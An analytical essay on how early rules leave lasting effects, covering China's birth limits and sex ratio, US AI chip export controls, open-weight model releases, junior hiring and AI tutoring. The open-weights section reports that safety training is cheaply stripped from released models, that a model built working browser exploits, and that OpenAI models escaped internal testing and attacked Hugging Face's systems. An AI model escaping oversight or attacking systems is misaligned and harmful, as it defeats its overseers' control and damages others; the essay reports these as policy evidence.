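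Dividing the rise into shares by cause can also mislead, because causes that multiply each other's effects can have shares that add up to more than 100 per cent. Suppose the number of sex-selective abortions is the product of three factors: how many couples the limit leaves without a son, what fraction of them are willing to select, and what fraction of those can get a scan. If all three double, the total goes from 1 to 8, a rise of 7. If any one of them had stayed the same, the total would have reached only 4. Each factor therefore accounts for 4 of the 7, or 57 per cent, and the three shares add up to 171 per cent. One study can attribute nearly half of the rise to ultrasound and another can attribute more than half to the birth limit, and both can be correct.

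Chen and colleagues found direct evidence of this kind of interaction. In counties with low birth rates, which they take as a sign of strict enforcement, ultrasound made a second child 1.5 percentage points more likely to be a boy. In counties with high birth rates, the effect was 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Birth rates are an imperfect measure of enforcement because some couples want fewer children anyway, but in either case ultrasound affected the sex of second children mainly where families were small.

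The studies' headline numbers differ, but four of the five find the distortion among later births to couples without a son, and little or none at first births. The exception, Ebenstein, attributes the rise to more selection at first births as well as second ones. A birth limit wasn't strictly necessary for the imbalance, since land reform raised the sex ratio before the limit arrived. It wasn't sufficient either, since the fall in fertility in the 1970s had no such effect. The evidence supports the claim that birth limits made the imbalance considerably worse once selection was possible, but it doesn't support any particular percentage.

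### A checklist for other rules

An official in 1980 could not have known any of these estimates, but most of the ingredients were in plain view. Three questions would have brought them together:

1. **Who is constrained?** The answer should be a specific group. For the birth limit it was couples whose first child was a girl, about half of all couples.
2. **What do they still want?** A rule can forbid a second or third child without changing why people wanted one. Rural parents still needed support in old age, and most had no pension.
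3. **Which tool is about to become cheap?** The relevant price is the one a few years ahead. Xi'an had an ultrasound machine in 1965, other provincial capitals were acquiring them in the late 1970s, and Chinese factories had begun to make them.

The answers can give an upper limit on the side effect. In the example of 1,000 couples, if all of the 79 per cent who wanted a boy next had selected successfully at the second birth, the overall ratio would have been about 177. The real national figure was always far lower, because most couples who wanted a son did not use sex selection. A range of 105 to 177 is nearly useless as a forecast, but it is quite a good warning, because it shows that the effect could be very large and which births would reveal it first.

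Looking for side effects early matters because the tool is hard to take away later. China banned prenatal sex determination in 1989, but hospitals needed ultrasound machines for ordinary medicine, and a doctor could reveal the sex of a fetus without leaving any record. Abortion was also so common under the birth limit that officials could seldom prove a couple had chosen one because of the fetus's sex, as Zhu and colleagues point out.

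### US export controls on AI chips

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The people constrained are Chinese AI developers, and what they still want is computing power, both to train models and to run them for customers. They have had several ways to get it or to need less of it:

- They could rent. A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy a top Nvidia chip could still pay for time on one in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains.
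- They could get restricted chips anyway. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the amount that reached China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At very roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be about a million chips.
- They could buy Chinese chips.
- They could build models that need less computing power, or use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

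In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict the renting of AI chips. Its new rule increases scrutiny of chip sales to third-party data centres abroad and requires licences for five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). It also counts remote access to powerful chips as an export, and providers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers delayed or cancelled after the rule, so renting was a large part of the response. The firm thinks Chinese labs may now do more of their training at home.

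Critics say the controls sped up the industry they were supposed to hold back. A Chinese developer that can't buy from Nvidia buys from a Chinese chipmaker instead, and the extra sales pay for better chips. Engineers also have more reason to get the most out of each chip when chips are scarce. Defenders reply that Chinese developers have still had less computing power than they wanted, and that this has kept their models behind.

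*US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports support for both positions. Chinese analysts expected tighter controls to limit access to advanced computing to some extent, but thought demand for affordable AI services could speed up the shift to domestic chips. The article also cites a CNBC report that tighter limits on access to Nvidia chips, combined with efforts to stop distillation, could widen the gap between leading Chinese and American models through 2027. It appeared in a Chinese state newspaper, which has a strong incentive to promote domestic chips, so its admission that the controls hurt is some evidence that they do.

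These arguments are all expectations, though, and don't measure what the controls have done so far. The smuggling estimate is a problem for both sides, because if about a million restricted chips got through, the controls held Chinese developers back less than intended, and those developers also had less need to buy Chinese chips.

I think the defenders are probably right about the short run, and the critics' claim about domestic chips is plausible but unproven. Losing access to a chip hurts within months, while a chip industry takes years to build, so evidence from the first few years will tend to make the controls look better than they may turn out to be.

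The claim about efficient models seems weaker to me, because every AI company wants to spend less on computing. Testing it would require checking whether Chinese labs became more efficient faster than labs that could buy any chip. To test the claim about domestic chips, one would compare the kinds of chip that the controls cover with the kinds they don't. This is the same design as comparing the Han with the minorities, and it has a similar weakness, since the Chinese government might have invested in advanced chips anyway.

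The chip case also suggests an addition to the third question. Whoever writes a rule should ask whether it will direct money to the tools people use to get round it. Ultrasound would have become cheaper with or without a birth limit, but domestic chips may become cheaper and better partly because the controls push customers towards them, much as the birth limit led the state to subsidise abortion. For the November rule, that means checking, before the next tightening, whether former renters move to Chinese chips.

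## Separating the rule, the behaviour and the consequences

China's government has repealed nearly all of its limit on births. Yet in 2025 the country had fewer births than in any year since records began in the 1950s, and it has millions more young men than young women. Whether the policy was reversible depends on what one hopes to get back, so it helps to ask three questions:

1. **The rule:** can the people in charge repeal it and stop enforcing it?
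2. **The behaviour:** once the rule is gone, will people act as they would have acted without it?
3. **The consequences:** can anyone remove what built up while the rule was in force, and if not, how long will it last?

Behaviour and consequences are easy to confuse because both affect headline numbers such as yearly births, which depend on how many children each woman has and how many women there are. Analysts can separate them by measuring behaviour as a rate, such as births per woman or boys born per 100 girls, and consequences as a stock, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34.

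The second question is what people would do now without the rule, which may differ from what they did before it. Chinese women were having 2.7 or 2.8 children each at the end of the 1970s. Few countries as rich as China is today have fertility that high, so a repeal that doesn't bring back that level hasn't necessarily failed.

| Case | Rule | Behaviour | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, births | Limit raised to two in 2016 and three in 2021 | Fertility just under 1 in 2025 and still falling | Fewer and fewer potential mothers until at least 2050 |
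| China, sex selection | Ban on prenatal sex tests since 1989 | Sex ratio at birth down from 121 in 2004 to 111.5 in 2025 | About 117 men per 100 women aged 15 to 24 |
| South Korea, sex selection | Ban on telling parents the sex from 1987, since lifted | Ratio about 116 in 1990, normal by about 2010 | Surplus of men born in between |
| Singapore, births | Two-child campaign replaced in 1987 | Fertility about 1.6 in 1987, below 1 since 2023 | Small generations since the late 1970s |
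| Iran, births | Birth-control drive of 1989 reversed from 2012 | Fertility about 2 in 2000, about 1.7 now | Very large 1980s generation followed by much smaller ones |

Singapore and Iran both changed the direction of their population policies much more easily than that of their birth rates, though neither had anything as harsh as China's quotas. In the 1970s, Singapore's government urged couples to stop at two children and charged higher hospital fees to those who didn't. In 1987 it began urging couples who could afford it to have three or more. Fertility rose briefly and then resumed its fall, and Asia Sentinel's *China demographics problem grows* describes Singapore as having tried in vain to solve the problem for four decades. Iran's government promoted small families from 1989 and withdrew some benefits from fourth and later children, then cut its support for contraception from 2012.

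### Births after the repeal

China has reversed its rule and is redirecting the organisation that enforced it. The research institute MERICS reports that family planning still has its own department within the National Health Commission, and that the department's work is shifting from strict birth control towards encouraging births. Explaining why the repeal took 35 years requires looking at who had the power to change the policy.

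The behaviour hasn't followed. Births in China fell from about 18 million in 2016 to 7.92 million in 2025, partly because there were fewer women of childbearing age. In 2020 there were about 12 million births, and that year's census put fertility at 1.3 births per woman. By 2025 fertility was below 1.0, according to BOFIT's *China's birth rate fell to a record low last year* (2026). Between 2020 and 2025 births fell by a third and births per woman by about a quarter, so most of the fall came from a change in behaviour. Births fell faster than the UN expected in 2024, when it projected 8.7 million births in 2025 and more than 8 million a year until the late 2040s.

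Some couples did have more children after China lifted the one-child limit. In 2022 about 39 per cent of newborns were second children and 15 per cent were third children, according to China Daily. That leaves 46 per cent of 9.56 million births, or about 4.4 million first children. There were then nearly 8 million women at each age in the mid-twenties, and even more at slightly older ages. If almost every woman still had at least one child, there would have been roughly twice as many first births. Later marriage explains part of the gap, since delayed births may still happen. But the one-child limit never restricted first births, so lifting it could not have increased them directly.

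The government is now trying to raise births by paying a subsidy of 3,600 yuan (about 530 US dollars) a year for each young child. Xinhua's *China fosters birth-friendly environment with better services* (2026) reports that more than 25 million children had received it for 2026 by August, which implies a yearly cost of at least 90 billion yuan. Fortune reports that the government has also put a 13 per cent tax on contraceptives. It quotes the demographer He Yafu, who thinks the subsidy is "too small" to raise the birth rate meaningfully.

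BOFIT finds no visible effect of the subsidy so far, but 2025 was too early for one. The government announced the subsidy that July, so babies conceived in response could not be born before spring 2026. Even after that, a small effect would not be surprising, because the subsidy is worth only a few weeks' income a year to most families, while fines for an unauthorised birth often came to several years' income. A state can usually take far more from people than it can afford to give them, which makes it easier to discourage births than to encourage them.

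### A sex ratio that fell before the limit did

The sex ratio at birth has partly recovered, but most of the recovery came before all couples could have two children. According to UNFPA (2024), the United Nations agency for population, the ratio fell from 121.2 in 2004 to 117.6 in 2013 and 112.6 in 2015, which cut the excess over the natural 105 by more than half. Progress has nearly stopped since then. The ratio was 111.7 in 2017, 111.1 in 2022 and 111.5 in 2025.

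Better recording of girls may explain part of the earlier fall in the ratio, as parents had less and less reason to hide daughters. Exemptions for couples in which one or both partners were only children may also have helped. But if the limit had been the main cause of the high ratio, the largest improvement should have come after 2016.

The ratios for first births suggest one reason why it didn't. UNFPA (2024) gives a ratio for first children of 105.4 in 1990, 107.1 in 2000 and 113.7 in 2010. Sex selection had begun with couples whose first child was a girl, but by 2010 it had spread to first pregnancies. By the 2020 census the ratio for second births was close to normal again, but the ratio for all births was still 111.3, so first and third births together must have had a higher ratio. Some couples probably want only one child and want it to be a boy, and permission to have a second doesn't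 change their choice.

South Korea's sex ratio at birth returned to normal even though fertility there fell to among the lowest in the world, so small families don't make sex selection permanent. The usual explanation is that parents stopped needing sons as they moved to cities, gained pensions and saw their daughters earn wages. The law against revealing a fetus's sex probably helped too. China may follow the same course, but the repeal of birth limits would then be only a small part of the reason.

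### The surplus of men

Whatever happens to the ratio at birth, China already has several generations with too few women. Asia Sentinel gives the UN's 2024 counts by age:

| Age now | Men (millions) | Women (millions) | Men per 100 women | Years until this group is 25 to 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–29 | 44.4 | 38.4 | 116 | 0 |
| 20–24 | 42.5 | 36.3 | 117 | 5 |
| 15–19 | 45.6 | 38.9 | 117 | 10 |
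| 10–14 | 48.5 | 41.8 | 116 | 15 |
| 5–9 | 42.7 | 37.5 | 114 | 20 |
| 0–4 | 24.9 | 22.5 | 111 | 25 |

The shortage of women in their late twenties will be slightly worse in ten years than it is now and still about as bad in fifteen. Even if sex selection stopped tomorrow, the change would not affect that age group for 25 years.

The 2020 census counted 17.52 million more men than women aged 20 to 40. Part of this gap is natural, because slightly more boys than girls are born even without sex selection. Mei and Jiang allow for this by dividing the number of men by 1.05 to get the expected number of women, and find that 7.32 million women are missing. The same method gives about 12.6 million missing women aged 15 to 29 in the UN counts. That is a larger number from a narrower range of ages, so the most unbalanced generations are only now starting to marry.

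Estimates of the damage have come down before. Official birth figures for 1980 to 2000 imply 112.9 boys per 100 girls, but the ratio was 108.9 when the 2020 census counted the same generations as adults. Mei and Jiang attribute much of the gap to daughters whose parents did not report their births. The figures for today's teenagers could also be somewhat too high, though parents have had little reason to hide a child since 2016.

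The shortage is more severe among people who are still single. Suppose a generation has 117 men and 100 women, and 80 couples marry. That leaves 37 men and 20 women, a ratio of 185 men per 100 women. Men who don't marry also keep looking for years and compete with younger men. UNFPA cites models in which, after 2030, single men looking to marry outnumber single women by 50 to 60 per cent in China and India. It also cites a projection by the demographer Christophe Guilmoto that up to 15 per cent of Chinese men will still be unmarried at 50 in 2055. That projection assumed the sex ratio at birth would be normal by 2020, which didn't happen.

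People can sometimes adapt to an imbalance of this kind. Romania banned most abortions in 1966 and births jumped. Women usually married men about three years older, so the women born just after the ban outnumbered the men they would normally have married. *Abortion Ban and the Next Generation's Family Formation Decisions* cites evidence that more of these women formed unions with men their own age or younger. That worked because the imbalance was between neighbouring birth years. In China, every birth year for decades has had too few women, so a man who marries a younger or older woman leaves one fewer for someone else.

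Moving within the country has the same limitation. *Love is Elsewhere*, a study of migration and marriage in China, finds that it does not solve the national shortage of women. The study estimates that the least-educated men have the worst prospects, with about 0.6 suitable partners available per man after allowing for competition. Some well-educated women, especially in rural areas, also lack suitable partners, because they and the least-educated men rarely marry each other. Without the immigration of millions of women, the shortage will last until the affected generations grow old.

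### Whether the limit caused what remains

A condition that persists after a rule is repealed counts against the rule only if the rule caused it. Whether the one-child policy caused China's low fertility is far from settled, and much of the debate concerns an official claim that the policy prevented 400 million births.

*Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, by Martin Whyte, Wang Feng and Yong Cai, traces the claim that the policy prevented 400 million births to a study sponsored by the government's birth-planning commission. The study drew a straight line through the birth rates of 1950 to 1970, extended it to 1998, and counted the gap between the line and actual births as births prevented. This gave 338 million prevented births since 1970. Officials later raised the figure to 400 million and moved the starting date to 1980, which credited the whole effect to the one-child policy.

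The straight-line projection had China's birth rate falling only to 28.4 per 1,000 people by 1998. Whyte, Wang and Cai compared it with 16 countries that had similar birth rates to China's in 1970 but no compulsory programme. Those countries averaged 22.0 in 1998. China's economy grew faster than theirs, so its birth rate would probably have fallen faster too, even without compulsion. The researchers accept that coercion drove the steep decline of the 1970s, but give economic development most of the credit for the smaller decline after 1980.

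Goodkind (2017), in *The Astonishing Population Averted by China’s Birth Restrictions*, turned the critics' own comparison against them. He projected China's population as if its fertility had followed those 16 countries, and then did the same with Vietnam and India. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2018), in *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?*, reran his calculation with a smaller rebound in fertility after 1979. The results depend heavily on what each side assumes would have happened instead:

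| Assumed course of fertility | Extra people in China by 2015 |
|---|---|
| No birth planning from 1970, decline as in India | 940 million |
| No birth planning from 1970, decline as in the 16 countries | 520 million |
| Decline from 1970 as in Vietnam | 360 million |
| No limits after 1979, jump to 4.6 births per woman in 1980 | 400 million |
| No limits after 1979, rebound to somewhat above 3 births | 130 to 239 million |

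Goodkind's totals are large partly because they include the children that missing girls would have had, who make up most of the prevented births in his projection from 2012 onwards. This is a good reason not to judge the one-child era only by how far fertility fell after 1980, since a modest fertility gap that lasts 35 years can affect more people than a large one that lasts ten.

Goodkind's figure of 400 million for the one-child era is much weaker. Wang and colleagues point out that it requires fertility to rise from 2.8 to 4.6 in a single year. Goodkind gives two reasons to expect a rebound: the government let couples marry earlier from 1980, and the end of collective farming weakened the officials who enforced the limits. But the government relaxed the marriage rules largely because it thought the one-child limit had made them unnecessary, so without the limit it would probably have kept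 them.

Wang and colleagues also object that China would not have dropped birth control altogether without the one-child policy. The realistic alternative was to keep the two- or three-child limits of the 1970s, and the 400 million figure includes births that those limits would have prevented. They don't offer the lower range as their own estimate, because they think no simple projection can be accurate. Still, a figure near 400 million now looks hard to defend, and the one-child limit alone could have prevented fewer than 130 million births if the 1970s programme would have kept working.

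Yicheng county, in Shanxi province, comes close to a direct test. From the 1980s it allowed couples two children if they married late and spaced the births. Wang and colleagues cite it and similar places as evidence that China could have had a smoother fall in fertility without the sharp rise in the sex ratio. Goodkind replies that enforcement in Yicheng was also highly coercive, and that its birth rate had been below the provincial average since the 1940s. His reply weakens Yicheng as evidence about voluntary family planning, but it matters less for the choice between a one-child and a two-child limit, since both involved coercion.

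### Neighbours without a compulsory limit

Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Thailand all have very low fertility, though none of them had compulsory birth quotas. If China would have reached the same level without them, we should not expect repealing them to reverse its current low fertility.

Goodkind thinks China reached low fertility two or three decades too soon. Its fertility fell to 1.5 births per woman in about 2000, when yearly income per person was 2,880 dollars, adjusted for local prices. Thailand was more than three times as rich when it reached the same fertility in 2009, and Taiwan was more than nine times as rich in 2001. When other Asian countries passed 3,000 dollars per person, their fertility was at least 2.1, except in Vietnam, where it was 1.9.

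However, China's income per person quadrupled between 1990 and 2003. At that pace, China would have taken about 10 years from 2000 to reach Thailand's level and about 21 years to reach Taiwan's. China's very low fertility therefore came about a decade early by Thailand's standard, and two decades or more early only by comparison with its richest neighbours. Wang and colleagues doubt that income determines when fertility falls this low, since the countries in the comparison reached a fertility rate of 1.5 at incomes from about 3,000 to 38,000 dollars. They note that fertility in Thailand has followed much the same path as in China since the mid-1980s.

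Vietnam is Goodkind's best case. It had a two-child policy from the late 1980s, with fines of two to seven months' income, compared with two to seven years' income in China. Its fertility levelled off near two children per woman. Wang and colleagues answer that the two economies diverged. By 2015 China was more than three times as rich as Vietnam, and 56 per cent of its people lived in cities, compared with 34 per cent in Vietnam.

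Both sides can explain the weak response to the repeal, so it can't settle this dispute. If development had already reduced the number of children people wanted, the limit no longer held many couples back by 2016. Goodkind argues that two decades of harsh enforcement had "reprogrammed" what parents wanted, so the limit was no longer needed. In surveys from around 2008, most parents in Jiangsu and Shanghai who were allowed two children intended to have one and gave economic reasons, but Goodkind points out that people may not know where their preferences came from.

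The comparison with Thailand suggests that very low fertility would have arrived without the limits, perhaps ten years later. If so, the policy is partly responsible for the shortage of young women and for the small size of the generations born from the 1990s onwards. It has much less to do with why a couple in 2026 decides against having a child.

### The low-fertility trap

There is one way in which an early push could still matter. In 2006 the demographers Wolfgang Lutz, Vegard Skirbekk and Maria Rita Testa proposed that fertility can fall so low that it keeps itself down. Their *low-fertility trap hypothesis* has three parts:

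- Fewer births now mean fewer potential mothers later, which is negative momentum.
- Young people who grow up among small families come to want small families themselves, and then have fewer children than they want, as most generations do.
- An ageing population lowers what young adults can expect to earn after taxes and pension contributions, compared with the standard of living they grew up with, so they put off having children.

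People who use the idea often put the threshold at about 1.5 births per woman. Negative momentum reduces the number of births without changing the fertility rate, so the hypothesis depends on the other two parts. There is some evidence that small families lower the number of children people consider ideal. In surveys from around 2001, young adults in Germany and Austria gave an ideal family size of about 1.7 children, well below the two that Europeans usually named. Growing up under the one-child policy had a similar effect in China.

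Fertility in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore fell below 1.5 by the early 2000s, and none of them has had a lasting recovery. But in Europe, fertility rose in Czechia from about 1.1 in 1999 to 1.8 in 2021, and in Germany from below 1.3 in the mid-1990s to about 1.6 in 2016, partly because women who had delayed having children then had them. Both countries have since dropped back below 1.5, which a low-fertility trap doesn't explain well either, since they had already escaped it.

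Fertility could also stay low because the original causes are still there, such as expensive housing, long working hours and later marriage. A few years of very generous support would show which explanation is right. If there is a trap, the support could lift fertility above the threshold, where it would stay after the payments ended. If the original causes are still operating, fertility would fall again. No East Asian government has yet raised fertility enough to test this.

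## Sorting early AI decisions by what they leave behind

A company can delete a model from its website, reopen a trainee scheme or switch off a classroom chatbot about as fast as a government can repeal a birth limit. The effects that remain are very different in each case.

### Publishing a model's weights

In 2024 Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. Deleting it did not remove the copies that several people had already downloaded, and copies soon spread across the internet, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

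A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of open release. Some of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open weights, so they have little reason to exaggerate the problem.

Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, can remove a model from its site, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers. Motivated ones can still find a copy elsewhere. Developers can fix a flaw in a closed model for every user at once, but when they release a model for download, people who run their own copies may never install the update.

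The safeguards that developers train into a model, such as refusing to help with a cyberattack, are fairly easy to remove once the weights are public. Researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model from 2023, for less than $200 of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). The largest current models cost far more to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect their misuse to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But one such group can publish its altered version for everyone else to use. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, according to Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026). That count doesn't show how many could do serious harm.

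Developers get more lasting protection by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, because nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never had. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that this filtering resists hostile retraining ten times better than safeguards added later. A user can still give the model the missing information along with the request.

Some of the harm from open weights could arrive much sooner than the harm from a birth limit did. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of Z.AI's open model GLM-5.3. The model used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers can reduce this harm by delivering fixes faster, without removing any copies of the model. There is no equally quick response to a model that helps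 someone make a pathogen.

### What openness is worth, and when a release adds little

Open weights let outside researchers examine a model and check the developer's claims about it. A hospital can run its own copy without sending patient records to anyone, and people can adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect. Permanence also helps, because a company can't withdraw a model that a clinic depends on.

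Defenders also use open models. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models escaped internal testing in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face's systems. According to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026), Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to investigate the breach, and Chinese models make up 41 per cent of downloads from its platform. But nobody has a good estimate of the total benefit of open models. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open models and had to infer these effects from research on open science and open-source software.

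Supporters of openness also argue that a release matters less when similar models are already public. They judge a release by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds beyond what people can already do. Suppose a developer publishes a model four months before a rival would have published an equally capable one. The copies last indefinitely, but the decision adds only four months of harm and benefit.

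The US government's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. At the time, Epoch AI estimated that open models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. In May 2026 it put the average gap at four months, and in October it estimated 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities. The UK's AI institute found a gap of four to seven months in cyber, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The leading open developer is therefore often the first to make a capability available without controls, and the marginal-risk argument does the least to justify that developer's releases.

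The argument is also weaker for a series of releases than for a single one. If twelve developers in turn each add 5 per cent to the risk from the models already public, the total risk rises by 80 per cent. A rival's choice also depends partly on earlier releases, since each one makes it easier for the next developer to say that its own model changes little.

DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer of open models, adopted a policy in December 2026 that partly deals with this. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, which the company applies separately to areas such as cyberattacks and biological risks. DeepSeek can release a model that is less capable than the strongest existing open one. A model that matches or beats it needs further analysis and approval, and at the highest tier the company must document a safety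 margin below its own red lines. The threshold based on existing open models will rise as they improve, but the red lines will stay fixed unless DeepSeek moves them.

Any ranking therefore needs to treat two kinds of open release separately. The first release to make a dangerous capability available to everyone leaves more behind than almost any other AI decision. Releasing a model that is clearly weaker than those already available adds more copies, but lets people do little that they couldn't do before.

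### Junior recruitment and the age structure of a profession

Expertise builds up over a career, so a profession has an age structure, as a population does. Suppose a profession recruits 100 people a year and everyone stays for 40 years. Employers halve recruitment for ten years because AI does much of the junior work, then return to 100 a year.

| Years since the cut began | Under 10 years' experience | 10 to 20 years | 20 to 30 years | 30 to 40 years | Total staff |
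|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 10 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,500 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,500 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 3,500 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 3,500 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

Total staff never falls by more than 12.5 per cent, which many employers could absorb. But in year 20, a decade after recruitment recovers, the profession has only half the usual number of people with 10 to 20 years' experience, who often run projects and supervise trainees. The gap then moves up through the senior ranks and closes only in year 50.

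Extra recruitment restores the headcount but not the experience. If employers hire 150 people a year between years 10 and 20, the total returns to 4,000, but with 1,500 juniors and 500 mid-career staff, there are three juniors for each mid-career person instead of one. Part of the shortage can also pass to the next generation. If each mid-career person can supervise at most 1.5 juniors, 500 of them can supervise only 750.

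In practice, many people leave a profession early, which makes the gap fade sooner, and others join from neighbouring fields.

An employer can reopen its junior posts within a year. Getting people trained again takes longer, because students will have chosen other degrees and the people who ran the training may have left. A firm can hire experienced staff from competitors, but this can't fix a shortage across the whole profession, just as migration within China can't fix the national shortage of women. Each firm can therefore save money by leaving the training to others, and nobody decides how many people the profession trains in total.

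### The evidence on junior hiring

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to follow employment by age from late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to mid-2025. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 13 per cent in the most exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks, and were less visible where they used it to assist workers.

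Junior programmers might have lost out even without AI, because interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The researchers therefore compared occupations within the same firm at the same time, and checked that the result held when they excluded technology firms. The comparison accounts for shocks that hit a whole firm, but not for reasons unrelated to AI for cutting junior posts in particular occupations.

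Lichtinger and Hosseini (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, studied CVs and job advertisements from about 285,000 US companies. They counted a company as having adopted AI if it had advertised for people to integrate it. From 2023, junior employment at these companies fell relative to the others, while senior employment kept growing. The fall came mostly from hiring fewer juniors rather than dismissing more of them, as in the example above. But companies that adopt AI early may differ from the rest in other ways.

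Other studies found no clear effect on the labour market. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel and colleagues, 2025) measured how fast the mix of occupations in the United States was changing and found no discernible disruption 33 months after ChatGPT's release. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records, and ruled out average effects on earnings or hours of more than about one per cent.

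In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers exposed to AI, but they did find tentative signs that young people were finding jobs in exposed occupations less often.

These results conflict less than they seem to. If people aged 22 to 25 are 8 per cent of all workers and a fifth of them are in the most exposed occupations, a 13 per cent fall in employment among that fifth is only 0.2 per cent of total employment. A study of the whole labour market would miss it, much as a random sample of Chinese parents would have missed sex selection at second births. The Danish result mainly concerns people who already had jobs, whereas a hiring cut affects people who don't.

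Junior hiring in exposed occupations has therefore probably slowed in the United States, and AI is probably one of the causes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured a far smaller slowdown than the halving in the example. In a profession of 4,000, a 13 per cent shortfall among the last four years' recruits would be 52 people. But most of these data end in 2025, and AI systems have since become much better at junior work.

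### When knowledge passes between generations

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models an economy in which young workers pick up skills that nobody writes down by doing routine tasks alongside experts. In the model, AI lets the experts do more of those tasks alone, so output rises immediately. But the young workers learn less, become weaker experts and have less to teach the next generation.

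Ide roughly estimates that automating entry-level work could lower the yearly growth of US income per person by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points in the long run. If growth would otherwise be 2 per cent a year, income per person after 30 years would be 1.5 to 10 per cent lower than it would have been without the automation. The range is wide because it is uncertain how much entry-level work firms will automate.

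AI assistants could also help pass on knowledge by giving beginners advice that they once got only from experienced colleagues. Ide finds that such assistants recover part of the loss but can also give young workers less reason to learn the job by doing it.

The missing experts may not matter if AI can do their work by the time anyone needs them. A recruitment cut that began in 2025 would cause a shortage of mid-career workers between about 2035 and 2045, and by then AI could well do most of what a mid-career lawyer or programmer does. In that case, young people who had spent ten years training for those jobs would have wasted much of their effort. This argument is serious, and it applies best to work whose results are easy to check, such as code that can be tested. It applies less well where the law requires a qualified person to take responsibility, or where people need expertise to notice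 the AI's mistakes.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five or perhaps ten years. US radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so if hospitals had followed this advice, the supply of new ones would have stopped in about 2021. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa, 2025) reports that US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025 and that unfilled posts were at a record high. Current systems can do far more than those of 2016, and similar advice could be right if given now. But an employer who acts on it too early will find out only when there is already a shortage of trainees.

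### AI in schools

A pupil who starts school at six in 2026 will leave at 18 in 2038. If working lives last about 45 years, each year's school-leavers replace only about 2 per cent of the workforce, so in 2048 fewer than a quarter of workers will have had AI throughout their schooling. Any resulting change in what people can do without AI, for better or worse, could take twenty years to appear in national figures on skills or productivity.

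Tests can reveal a problem earlier, but only if pupils take them without AI. For *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey different kinds of help with maths practice. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than pupils without one, but in an exam without the chatbot they scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

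Three randomised trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 point in different directions:

- Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* reports that eight weeks of teacher-led use of the company's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That would move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile, and it exceeds a typical year's progress there. The stronger students gained most.
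- Oreopoulos and Low, in *One Click Away*, studied Khan Academy's exercises with an AI tutor in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. The gains were small and resembled those from the exercises without the tutor, which students seldom used.
- Liu and colleagues, in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, compared sections of the same courses taught by 30 instructors at a US university. Access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 36th percentile.

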